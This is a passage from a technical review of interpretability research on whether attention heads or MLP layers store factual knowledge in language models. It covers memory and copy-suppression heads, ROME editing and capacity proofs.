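To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts that a model had answered with the real capital and 100 that it had answered with the false one. They computed D for every head, picked out those that consistently favoured one answer, and tested the effect of changing each one's strength. They called the head with the largest effect in favour of the real capital the *memory head*, and the one with the largest effect in favour of the false capital the *in-context head*. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, the memory head is L15H7.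 The in-context head is L19H14 in most of the paper, though some passages give its head number as 12 or 4.

They changed a head's strength by multiplying its value vectors by a constant, α. The output projection is linear, so this multiplies the head's output by α. An α of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's contribution, and a negative value reverses it.

The best setting for the memory head was −0.7. Across all the prompts, it raised the share of replies giving the false capital from 26 to 86.2 per cent and cut the share giving the real one from 43 to 4 per cent. It also removed the effect of how common the names were.

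This is a striking result for one head, but multiplying its output by −0.7 reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it. If the head had been adding 2 to the score of "Warsaw", it would now subtract 1.4. The form of the replies also changed. The number beginning with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92 per cent of those 57,440 gave the false capital. So the model had largely switched to repeating the prompt's sentence, which may explain part of the increase in false answers.

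Getting the model to answer with the real capital was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of such answers only from 43 to 50 per cent, and weakening the in-context head did no better. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough because the MLP layers also hold facts.

They then split the memory head's OV matrix into separate input and output directions and projected the output directions onto the vocabulary. Many of these directions gave words related to places. One, for example, gave "Italian", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples". The in-context head gave no clear groups. They conclude that the memory head deals with geography and not with truth in general. Consistent with this, when they applied the same heads and settings to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, both kinds of answer became less common and invalid answers became more common.

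A list of place names shows which words the head can affect, but not whether it raises or lowers their scores, because each output direction can do either, depending on the sign of what the head reads. L15H7 could therefore favour "Warsaw" by raising its score or by lowering that of "London". Scaling another head in the same model, L11H11, had a similar effect, but that head's output directions were much harder to interpret.

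The evidence that memory heads supply facts is better in the other two models that Yu and colleagues tested. In Pythia-2.8b, the memory head is L17H17, one of the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues studied. Given the Colosseum's vector, it writes "Italy" and "Rome". In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the memory head is number 19 in layer 35. This is the knowledge hub that links "Korean" to "Seoul" and "Hawai" to "Honolulu", if Yu and colleagues count from zero and Geva and colleagues count from one. Geva and colleagues seem to count from one, because they mention a head 25 in a model with 25 heads per layer. So researchers using different methods appear to have found the same heads, and those heads can promote the right place names in ordinary prompts.

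### Boosting two attention weights

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts. They tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and 144 heads, and Pythia-6.9B. For each model, they put 10,000 CounterFact prompts in the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The small GPT-2 favoured the copied answer in 96 per cent of cases.

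Two of its heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70 per cent of the support for the remembered answer. With both removed, the remembered answer won in 0.65 per cent of cases, down from 4.13 per cent.

These heads attend mainly to "Google" and not to "iPhone", although they look like memory heads. Their average contributions to the score of the copied answer are −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads in the model. Their contributions to the remembered answer are below average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues therefore conclude that the heads favor "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google".

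They tested this by multiplying the attention weight from the last token to the false answer by five in two heads of GPT-2 and three of Pythia-6.9B. They did this after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same. In GPT-2, changing these two weights out of 33,264 raised the share of cases in which the remembered answer won from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia, changing three out of 270,848 raised it from 30 to 50 per cent.

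A rough calculation shows why two weights can have such a large effect. Suppose the heads lower the score of "Google" only by reading that word. Multiplying the weights by five then lowers the score by a further 4 × (1.13 + 1.05) = 8.7, if we ignore the final normalisation and any response from later layers. Both answers normally end up with scores of around 15, so a change of this size can easily reverse their order.

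The intervention strengthens what the heads read from "Google" but not what they read from "iPhone", so it doesn't test whether the same heads also recall anything about the iPhone. It does show that lowering the copied answer is enough to change the prediction.

Ortu and colleagues found that models favoured the remembered answer over the one in the prompt more often when the two were similar words, reaching almost 45 per cent in Pythia-6.9B for the most similar pairs. This rate is therefore not a clean measure of how well a model knows a fact either.

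### Copy suppression

Researchers already knew L10H7 for a different reason. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had found in *Copy Suppression* that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the prompt, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. They call this copy suppression.

In the four-dimensional example, the head that carried "Italy" to the last position becomes a copy-suppressing head if we change the 1 in its W_O to −1. This also changes the eigenvalue of its OV matrix from 1 to −1. The new head stores no links between subjects and attributes, and it doesn't need to read the subject. If "Google" has a score of 15 and "Apple" has 14, lowering "Google" by 2 makes "Apple" the top answer, but some other part of the model had to retrieve "Apple" and give it a score of 14.

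L11H10 also suppresses copying, which leads to self-repair between the two heads. If we remove L10H7, "Google" is still a strong prediction at layer 11, so L11H10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in some Pythia models.

### What happens when the statement is true?

A head that suppresses copying would make any repeated word less likely, whether or not it is a false answer. But L10H7 and L11H10 may be more selective and suppress only answers that conflict with a fact the model has learned. They would then depend on the recalled fact, even if they didn't supply it.

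Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a reproduction study of this earlier work. They replaced the false statement with a true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", and boosted the same attention weights. The boost should have little effect if the heads suppress only false answers, but should make the model less likely to say "Apple" if they suppress copying in general.

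The share of right answers fell steadily in both models as the boost increased. In GPT-2, it was below 90 per cent when the weights were five times as large and below 70 per cent at ten times. In Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70 per cent at ten times, and the wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

The evidence for this seems good, with two qualifications. First, the fall was smaller than with false statements, where a fivefold boost roughly halved the number of answers GPT-2 copied. We would expect a smaller fall from general suppression, because the model has both copied and recalled "Apple" and has no strong rival answer. Second, multiplying an attention weight by ten could disrupt a model for unrelated reasons. To check, the researchers boosted randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2, using prompts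 with false statements. The model mostly kept repeating the false answer at boosts of up to ten, so boosting just any head by that much does not have the same effect.

### When the subject's name contains the answer

Campregher and colleagues also noticed that 62.3 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts contain the right answer in the subject's name. A model can correctly name the maker of "Microsoft Office 2007" by copying "Microsoft". In these cases, the "remembered" answer may also be copied, but from a different part of the prompt.

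They separated these prompts from the rest and boosted the weights by ten. GPT-2 gave the right answer 71 per cent of the time when the name contained it, but only 23 per cent of the time without that hint. In 45 per cent of the prompts without a hint, it gave neither the right answer nor the copied one. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where only 2,855 of the 10,000 prompts had a hint. On prompts without a hint, boosting raised that model's share of right answers from about 30 to about 40 per cent.

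Some of the GPT-2 failures may have occurred simply because the model did not know the facts. A second reproduction study, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), tested the models on the prompts in these datasets with nothing false before them. GPT-2 ranked the right answer first for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, even though Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model knew. Pythia-6.9B did so for 9,137. Campregher and colleagues used the original datasets, so many of their GPT-2 prompts may have asked for facts that the model could not recall.

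Dotsinski and colleagues built new sets from facts that each model did know. They also tried a prompt that follows the false statement with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", so that the model can't just complete the same sentence again. The table shows GPT-2's answers with and without a fivefold boost to L10H7 and L11H10.

| Prompt | Attention weights | Right answer | Copied answer | Neither |
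|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Boosted | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Boosted | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

(The zeros are there because the researchers removed all prompts where the unmodified model gave some third answer.)

Asking a question helped GPT-2 about as much as changing its attention. With the question, boosting removed 1,996 copied answers but added only 593 right ones. Most of those prompts moved to some third token, as we would expect if the heads push the copied answer down and the next most likely token replaces it. If the heads supplied the fact, most should have moved to the right answer. With the repeated sentence, the right answer was usually the next most likely token, so it replaced nearly all the copied answers that boosting removed.

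The wording of the false statement matters too. Campregher and colleagues wrote the two sentences in different patterns, for example by starting one with "Consider iPhone." Without any boost, GPT-2 answered correctly in 0.1 to 4 per cent of cases when both sentences had the same pattern, and in 3 to 22 per cent when the patterns differed. A model that seems to have poor recall in these experiments may just have a strong tendency to finish a repeated sentence in the same way.

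When Dotsinski and colleagues tried the method on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, they found only one head that strongly favoured the copied answer. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the correct answer, raised the share of correct answers only from 15 to 22 per cent. These effects may be spread over more heads in this model, or D may fail to detect heads that act through later layers.

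### Heads that work only for some topics

The memory head that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4b dealt with geography. To see whether other heads specialise too, Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject type and answer type. In GPT-2, a head's contribution depended mainly on the answer type, but the most important heads always favoured the same side.

Some heads in Pythia-6.9B favour either the copied answer or the remembered one, depending on the type of answer. For example, L24H5 favours the copied answer when the answer is a location and the remembered one when it is a language. Its D averages close to zero over the whole dataset, so a search based only on averages would miss it. When the researchers split its OV matrix into directions, they found mostly words about English-speaking Commonwealth countries.

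L20H18, one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted in Pythia-6.9B, has output directions for locations and languages. This specialisation would be unexpected if the head suppressed all copying equally. It might suppress copying only for certain kinds of word, or it might also supply some facts. We can't tell which from the topic of its output directions, for the same reason as with L15H7 in the smaller Pythia model.

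Specialisation also limits how useful these heads are for controlling a model. Dotsinski and colleagues found that boosting L10H7 and L11H10 made the right answer the more common one in only three categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. Vehicles and computers made up more than half of the original GPT-2 dataset, and nearly all of their prompts are about which company makes a product whose name usually starts with the company's name. The heads may seem specialised in cars and computers only because those prompts usually contain the answer.

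### Parametric heads in newer models

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for similar groups of heads in three models trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. They call heads *parametric* if they draw on knowledge stored in the model's parameters and *in-context* if they draw on the prompt.

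They used NQ-Swap, a set of 4,746 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage in which a false answer replaces the right one. The method had three steps:

1. Ask the question with the altered passage, and measure how much each head contributes to the false answer.
2. Ask the question without any passage, keep the cases where the model answers correctly, and measure how much each head contributes to the right answer.
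3. Average both measurements over the questions and subtract the second average from the first. The 100 heads with the highest results are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads.

They measured the contributions with AttnLRP, which divides the answer's score among the model's components, working backward one layer at a time. Unlike DLA, it also includes the effects that heads have on the answer through later layers.

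The measurement for parametric heads avoids much of the problem with copy suppression because it comes from prompts with no false answer to suppress. It also explains the score of the right answer alone instead of the difference between two answers, so a head that only lowers the score of "Google" would get no credit for the score of "Apple".

The researchers then removed heads by setting their attention weights to zero and measured how much of the reference answer still appeared in the model's reply. In Llama, removing 20 in-context heads when there was a passage, or 20 parametric heads when there was none, lowered this measure by 14 to 64 per cent, depending on the test. Removing all 100 lowered it by 44 to 69 per cent. Removing random heads made hardly any difference. The same heads also mattered on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the researchers had not used to find them.

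The two groups are not completely separate. Removing parametric heads barely affected answers from a passage, and when the passage was false, the model became slightly better at giving the passage's answer. But removing in-context heads also hurt answers from memory. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by showing that some in-context heads copy words from the passage, while others process the question, which the model needs to understand even when it answers from memory.

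Next, they tested what the parametric heads write. For example, they took the output of these heads at the end of the unfinished sentence "John Backus was born in" and inserted it into a question about the occupation of the actress Helena Bonham Carter. Llama answered with Backus's occupation, "computer scientist". Over many such pairs, the average score for replies containing the first person's attribute was 39 per cent in Llama, 44 per cent in Mistral and 35 per cent in Gemma. Inserting the output of random heads gave scores between 7 and 13 per cent.

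The unfinished sentence was about where Backus was born, but the heads' output still led to his occupation. These heads may write many facts about a person regardless of the prompt, much as the subject heads in Pythia-2.8b do. Or they may write only who the person is, and later layers look up the occupation when they process the new question. Kahardipraja and colleagues leave both possibilities open, since they expect these heads to contain information about the subject that may or may not include the answer. They also did not study how the heads interact with the MLP layers.

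They nevertheless describe parametric heads as storing knowledge, which their experiments don't establish. Removing a head or inserting its output can't show whether the fact came from the head's weights or from an earlier layer.

### Separating recall from suppression

Prompts with a false statement work well for finding heads that copy and heads that suppress copying. To find heads that recall facts with these prompts, researchers would need to look at the two answers' scores separately and at which words the head attends to. They could also replace "iPhone" with an invented product. A copy-suppressing head should still lower "Google" about as much as before, whereas a head that recalled Apple from "iPhone" should stop raising "Apple".

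The false statement could also interfere with recall. In "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the second "iPhone" comes after "Google" and can attend to it, so its vector may contain the false answer before any head at the end of the prompt reads it. A head that selects the maker from that vector might then write "Google" without copying it directly from the first sentence. Only the first "iPhone" is certain to be unaffected, because it comes before "Google".

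Adding a false statement to the prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so this test can't show where the model stores the fact. To find out, researchers have to change the weights and see whether the model still answers "Apple".

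## Evidence from editing and removing facts

Suppose researchers change some of a model's weights and it then outputs "Google developed the iPhone." This output alone is weak evidence that those weights stored the original fact, because a little extra training can make a model repeat almost any sentence. Researchers therefore also check whether the change carries over to paraphrases and consequences of the fact, and whether it leaves other facts unchanged.

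For attention heads, selecting and storing lead to different expectations.

| Change to the weights | If the upper heads select | If the upper heads store |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the heads for one subject | The answer also changes for other subjects with the same attribute, and the old fact stays in the subject's vector | The answer changes for that subject only, and the old fact is gone |
| Edit the earlier layers that enrich the subject | The unchanged heads write the new attribute | The unchanged heads go on writing the old one, provided they can still recognise the subject |

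### ROME and the case for MLP layers

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns MLP layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first used causal tracing to decide which weights to edit. This test, which Saynova and colleagues later used, adds noise to the subject and then restores undamaged outputs. Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

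They then treated the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a set of course notes, explain the idea. To store pairs of vectors, each with a key k and a value v, add up the products v kᵀ to get one matrix. If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying the matrix by any key returns exactly its value. With overlapping keys, the matrix can hold more pairs but returns them less accurately. (These keys and values are not the ones inside an attention head.)

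The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, adds one such pair. The key k is the MLP layer's internal activation at the subject's last token, averaged over several short texts. The value v comes from an optimisation, which searches for an output that would make the model predict the new answer without changing much what it predicts after "[subject] is a". ROME then changes the matrix W to

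W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C describes how keys vary across Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For another subject with key k′, the output shifts by r(v − Wk), where

r = (k′ᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The other subject gets 2 per cent of the change if r is 0.02, and nearly all of it if r is close to 1.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. After the edit, GPT-2 preferred the new answer to the old one in 100 per cent of cases for the original wording and 96.4 per cent for paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the right answer in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new sentence, also scored 100 per cent on the original wording, but only 40.4 per cent on the similar subjects.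 ROME's edits could also affect related facts. After one that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model placed the tower across from St Peter's Basilica.

ROME doesn't change any head's weights, yet the edited model gives the new answer at the end of the prompt. We would expect this if the heads select from attributes that earlier layers supply. But the optimisation can find any vector that leads to the new answer, including one much stronger than the model would normally produce. So the result shows that unchanged heads can pass on an attribute from an earlier layer, but not that they usually do.

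### Editing a fact where tracing doesn't find it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best where causal tracing locates the fact. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, they measured a tracing effect and a rewrite score at a range of layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers. The rewrite score is how much an edit at a given layer raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, facts with a high tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there.

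Rewrite scores were not higher where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

A ceiling effect could explain part of this, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little difference between facts for tracing to predict. But they got much the same result when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods, such as fine-tuning. They also tried erasing facts and making the model more confident of them. Across all these versions, the tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2 per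 cent of the variation.

An edit to one layer may override what other layers have written. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can influence the answer, but not that it held the original fact.

Hase and colleagues edited only MLP layers, but as far as I can see, the argument must also apply to attention heads, because both add their outputs to the same residual stream.

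ROMEдел

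## Evidence from theory and from small models trained on invented facts

Editing a large model can show which weights are able to change an answer, but not which weights originally stored it. Nobody knows exactly what the model's training data contained about the iPhone, or how much of its answer is a guess. Small models trained on invented facts remove some of this uncertainty. Researchers draw the facts at random, so the model can't infer them from anything else, and choose which weights training can change.

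Mathematicians can also prove how much a head's value and output projections could store. But a proof that a transformer can store facts in its heads doesn't show that training will put them there.

### Three facts in one matrix

An associative memory, the idea behind ROME, adds up one outer product for each fact. With row vectors e_i for subject i and u_i for its answer, the memory is the matrix

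W = Σ_i e_iᵀ u_i

and multiplying a subject's vector by it gives

e_s W = Σ_i (e_s · e_i) u_i

The output is a mixture of all the stored answers, each weighted by how similar its subject is to the subject in the prompt.

Suppose the facts are that Paris is the capital of France, Rome of Italy and Cairo of Egypt. The answers' vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so an answer's score equals its weight in the mixture. If the vectors for France, Italy and Egypt are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), Egypt's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other two, so the output is exactly the vector for "Cairo".

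Three vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. Let France be (1, 0), Italy (0, 1) and Egypt (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the scores the memory now gives.

| Subject | "Paris" | "Rome" | "Cairo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Italy | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Egypt | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Every right answer still comes first, but interference from the other facts has reduced its margin.

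The interference is worse when subjects share an answer. If the memory stores continents instead, France and Italy both add to "Europe". For Egypt, "Europe" then scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and "Africa" scores only 1. No matrix can get all three countries right, because Egypt's vector is 0.6 times France's plus 0.8 times Italy's. Any linear map that scores "Europe" above "Africa" for both France and Italy must do the same for Egypt.

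Different input vectors would solve the problem. If the vectors for European countries pointed in roughly one direction and those for African countries in another, a single matrix could easily separate them. But the vectors would then already contain the continent, and the matrix would just select it. The head that gets the sport right for 1,500 athletes seems to work this way.

### How many facts fit

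Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a matrix with d rows and d columns can store d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, if every subject has a different answer. They give each token a random vector of length 1. In a space with many dimensions, such vectors are nearly at right angles, so each stored fact interferes only a little with the others. If the input vectors were exactly at right angles, the matrix could store only d facts.

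Their proof also gives the size of the interference. For 5,000 facts in 768 dimensions, the right answer scores 1 higher on average than any particular wrong one, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. That gap is about seven standard deviations, so a wrong answer should hardly ever score higher, even across the 25 million pairs of subjects and wrong answers. The matrix therefore holds more than six times the 768 facts it could hold if their vectors had to be at right angles.

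A head's OV matrix has a lower rank than this, and at rank m its capacity grows with m × d. A 64-dimensional head in such a model could therefore hold very roughly a twelfth as much as the full matrix. If subjects share answers, a linear memory may hold as few as d facts, for the same reason that Egypt was placed in Europe in the earlier example. An MLP layer's capacity can grow with its parameter count even when answers repeat, because the layer includes a nonlinear step.

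### Storing facts in attention alone

The same researchers then designed a recall task. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation at random positions among meaningless tokens, followed by a token that marks the end. A model with one attention layer and one MLP layer has to find the subject and relation and predict the answer. Each relation has its own set of possible answers, so the possible capitals and the possible presidents don't overlap.

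They prove that attention alone can do this perfectly. The construction gives each head a group of subjects or a group of relations:

1. The key and query projections make the head attend to a token from its group if the prompt contains one, and otherwise to the end token, for which it writes nothing.
2. For a subject, the OV matrix writes the sum of all that subject's answers, whatever the relation. France gives "Paris" plus the name of its president.
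3. For a relation, the OV matrix writes the sum of all the answers that fit. "Capital" gives "Paris", "Rome", "Cairo" and so on.

Only the right answer is in both sums, so it scores about 2 while the others score 1 or 0. Interference can change each head's contribution by up to 0.2, so the right answer still scores at least 1.6 and every other token at most 1.4.

This closely resembles the arrangement of subject heads and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b. In the construction, though, the subject heads store the facts themselves, since the random vectors they read contain nothing about capitals or presidents. The resemblance supports the idea that adding heads' outputs together is a sensible way to recall facts, but we can't infer from it whether Pythia's heads store what they add.

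The scheme also depends on relations having separate sets of possible answers. Chopin was born in Poland and died in France. A subject head would raise both countries by 1, and so would a relation head for either "born in" or "died in", leaving a tie.

Attention alone succeeds if the model is wide enough and the heads' dimensions add up to at least roughly the number of subjects plus relations. If each relation has no more possible answers than there are relations, the number of attention parameters needed grows roughly linearly with the number of facts. In ordinary knowledge, relations have more possible answers than that. With ten relations and 1,000 possible answers for each, the construction needs about a hundred times as many parameters as linear growth would imply.

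If the same transformer has an MLP layer, it can store the facts there instead of in its attention heads. The heads' OV matrices then combine into the identity matrix, so attention outputs the sum of the subject's and relation's vectors, and the MLP layer turns that sum into the answer. The number of MLP parameters must grow about linearly with the number of facts. The heads don't recall the fact in any of the three senses, because they only combine the subject and relation.

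"About linearly" leaves out logarithmic factors, which are enormous in the formal theorem for attention alone. The required width and the required total of head dimensions each include the sixth power of a logarithm. If the number inside the logarithm is a million, these factors together multiply the parameter count by nearly 50 trillion. Proofs of this kind are deliberately loose, and trained models do far better, so the theorem is unsuitable for estimating how many facts the heads of a real model can hold.

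### Facts in the embeddings

The heads in that construction need to store facts partly because the embeddings are random. A real model learns its embeddings, and *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) considers what this makes possible. In its task, each relation pairs N subjects with the same N answers in a random order. Any answer can occur under any relation, so adding up two lists would often produce ties.

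They give each answer a code, a list of plus and minus ones, and build a subject's embedding by stacking the codes of its answers in blocks. With two relations, Chopin's embedding would be the code for "Poland" followed by the code for "France". The model has one head per relation. The "born in" head attends to Chopin only if the prompt contains "born in", and its OV matrix copies the first block into the place where the model reads its output. For any other relation, this head attends to the relation token, whose first block contains only zeros.

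For N subjects and R relations, the embedding needs 6R log₂ N + 6 log₂ R + 1 dimensions. With a million subjects and ten relations, that is about 1,217 dimensions, made up of ten blocks of roughly 120 and about 21 extra dimensions. If an MLP layer does the selecting instead, only one extra dimension is needed, and the total falls to 6R log₂ N + 1, or about 1,197.

All the information about who was born where is in the embedding table, and the heads only select from it. Picking one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the ten million facts take about 200 million bits. The table has room for them, since each of its million rows holds about 1,200 plus or minus ones, or 1.2 billion bits in total. The ten OV matrices contain only zeros and an identity block, and they would be the same for any other ten million facts.

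Ravfogel and colleagues point out that their construction has a similar total parameter count to earlier ones. It moves the facts from the weights that do the computing to a table that the model looks up anyway.

They also describe a version with only two heads per layer. Its first layer copies the subject's whole stack of blocks to the relation token. Each later layer erases half of the remaining blocks, so with 16 relations, four more layers reduce the blocks from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. The erasing heads write the negative of what they read, like the copy-suppressing heads in GPT-2. A group of heads can therefore select the answer by removing everything else, without needing a head that writes the answer.

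A name like "Pietro Mennea" has no row of its own in a real model's embedding table. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in such cases the structure may emerge in the middle layers instead. The enriched subject representation would then take the place of the table, and the layers that built it would hold the facts.

### Facts in a ready-made MLP

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) put all the facts in the MLP layer before training the rest of the model. They built or trained an MLP that turns each subject's vector into its answer's vector, froze it, and placed it in a one-layer transformer. They then trained the transformer to give the right answer when the subject appeared among junk tokens.

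A model trained like this could answer every question correctly without using the MLP's facts, by memorising the answers in its attention weights. To test for this, the researchers replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts and measured how often the model gave the new answers. If the attention weights held the old facts, the model would get many of the new answers wrong.

The models passed with more than 99 per cent accuracy after the researchers made four changes to the usual design. They used the same embeddings for the transformer and the MLP, removed the residual connections, froze the normalisation before the MLP, and set the value and output matrices to the identity and froze them.

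With the last change, the head passes on exactly the vector it reads, so it can't store a fact or even translate the subject's vector into a different form. When a head fetches the subject and a later MLP layer looks up the answer, the OV matrix therefore only has to copy the vector faithfully. This doesn't apply to the heads that Geva and colleagues studied, which write the answer themselves.

Freezing the matrices was also part of the design, so the experiment can't show that the facts would be stored in the MLP rather than the heads if the heads were trained. Dugan and colleagues found that the four changes together were sufficient. A plausible reason for freezing the OV matrix is that the MLP needs subject vectors in a fixed form, which a trainable head might alter.

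In a second task, with sentences about authors and their books, replacing the MLP again made the model give the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time, and raised its loss on the other tokens by only about 3 per cent. Replacing the whole MLP is a much cleaner edit than changing one fact at a time. When the researchers altered 10 per cent of the facts, it scored about twice as well as ROME and two related methods.

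Their MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the MLP construction of Nichani and colleagues, and MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than theirs. A small set of trained weights may therefore be able to store far more than the proofs show.

### What a head learns when it has no help

If only the attention weights are trained, any facts the model learns must be stored there. Nichani and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head, fixed embeddings and no MLP layer on facts about 16 subjects and four relations, with eight possible answers for each relation. To simplify the mathematics, they left out the softmax and made the head as wide as the model. The head learned all the facts, and they proved that it always will under these conditions.

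Training went through three stages. At first the model spread its probability evenly over all 32 answers, which gives a loss of log 32, or about 3.5. The loss then stayed for a while at log 8, or about 2.1, because the model had learned which eight answers fit each relation but was still ignoring the subject. At this stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name a random capital, which the researchers call a form of hallucination. Finally the model learned the subjects, and the loss fell towards zero.

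They prove that the model learns relations before subjects if there are many more subjects than relations. For four relations with eight answers each, the theorem requires at least 128 subjects, but the same order appeared with only 16, which suggests that the effect is more general. This order makes sense because each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in only a sixteenth. A softmax head with random embeddings went through the same middle stage, in which it acted as a relation head, and learned to use the subject later.

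This is the clearest evidence that training can make an OV matrix store facts. But storing them is easy here, because there are only 64 facts and each subject is a single token.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed a similar one-layer model but split each subject's name into several tokens. All the knowledge is in the matrix G that Geva and colleagues read from real heads, which holds a score for each pair of token and answer. Training approaches a solution in which each token gives higher scores to the answers it tends to occur with, and the head adds up the scores from all the tokens.

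The head therefore learns statistics about tokens, much like GPT-2's link from "Sven" to "Swedish". It can't store an exception for one particular Sven unless another part of his name distinguishes him.

Wang and colleagues also describe G as a simplified stand-in for the MLP layers of a modern model. They put the knowledge in the value and output matrices because that made the model simple enough to analyse, so their theory is not evidence that heads in larger models store facts.

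### Where the facts go when there is a choice

A full transformer can use both its heads and its MLP layers to store facts. To measure this capacity, Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer models of many shapes, some with most of their parameters in attention and others with most in the MLP. For each model, they looked for the largest set of random facts it could learn with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The number of facts grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, whatever the model's shape.

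They then kept the facts fixed, with 32 subjects, 32 relations and eight possible answers per relation, and varied the sizes of the MLP and attention separately. A model with a smaller MLP could still reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy if it had more attention parameters. A larger MLP could also make up for fewer attention parameters, as long as attention stayed above a minimum size. They take this as evidence that a model can store facts in both the MLP and attention at once.

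Counting bits supports this reading. Each of the 1,024 facts is a random choice among eight answers, so the model needs at least 3,072 bits to store them all. If the embeddings stay fixed and the MLP is too small to hold that much, attention must hold the rest. The query always comes from the end token in this task, so the key and query projections can give each token only one score per head. The value and output projections can store much more.

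But the count can't show where a model stores facts if either its attention matrices or its MLP layers would be big enough to hold them. Nichani and colleagues leave to future work the question of which of the two larger models use for particular facts.

An MLP layer normally has four times as many parameters as the value and output projections beside it, which gives some idea of how stored facts might be split between them. Ravfogel and colleagues cite an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that language models trained on synthetic facts can store about 2 bits per parameter. If every parameter stored that much, the 246 million value and output parameters in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 would hold nearly 500 million bits, enough for about 25 million facts with a million possible answers each.

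This is only a rough upper estimate, because the rate describes whole models and heads also perform many other functions. It gives no good reason to think that heads lack the room to store facts, but it doesn't show that they store any, since the MLP layers have four times as much room.

Trainable embeddings considerably reduce the width a model needs to store facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on up to 16 relations between 4,096 subjects and the same number of answers. With trainable embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to learn all the facts. With the subjects' embeddings frozen at random values, 16 relations took 512 dimensions. With eight relations, the width the trainable model needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theory predicts. The frozen model needed a width proportional to the number of subjects, or to the square root of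 that number if the MLP grew too.

They then tested whether the weights of the trained model held the facts. They replaced all the facts with new random ones, calculated the subject embeddings that would encode the new answers, and left every other weight unchanged. The model gave many of the new answers correctly without further training. When they repeated this with a model trained with frozen embeddings, its accuracy was close to chance. So when the embeddings could be trained, they seem to have stored most of the facts, even though the other weights could have stored them in a wider model.

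However, these experiments don't test the construction with one selecting head per relation. The single head in the trained models always attended equally to every token, so the MLP layer had to select the answer. The researchers report similar results when the model could learn its attention pattern, but the MLP was still available to do the selecting. The trained models stored facts in their embeddings, but whether heads would learn to select those facts without an MLP remains open.

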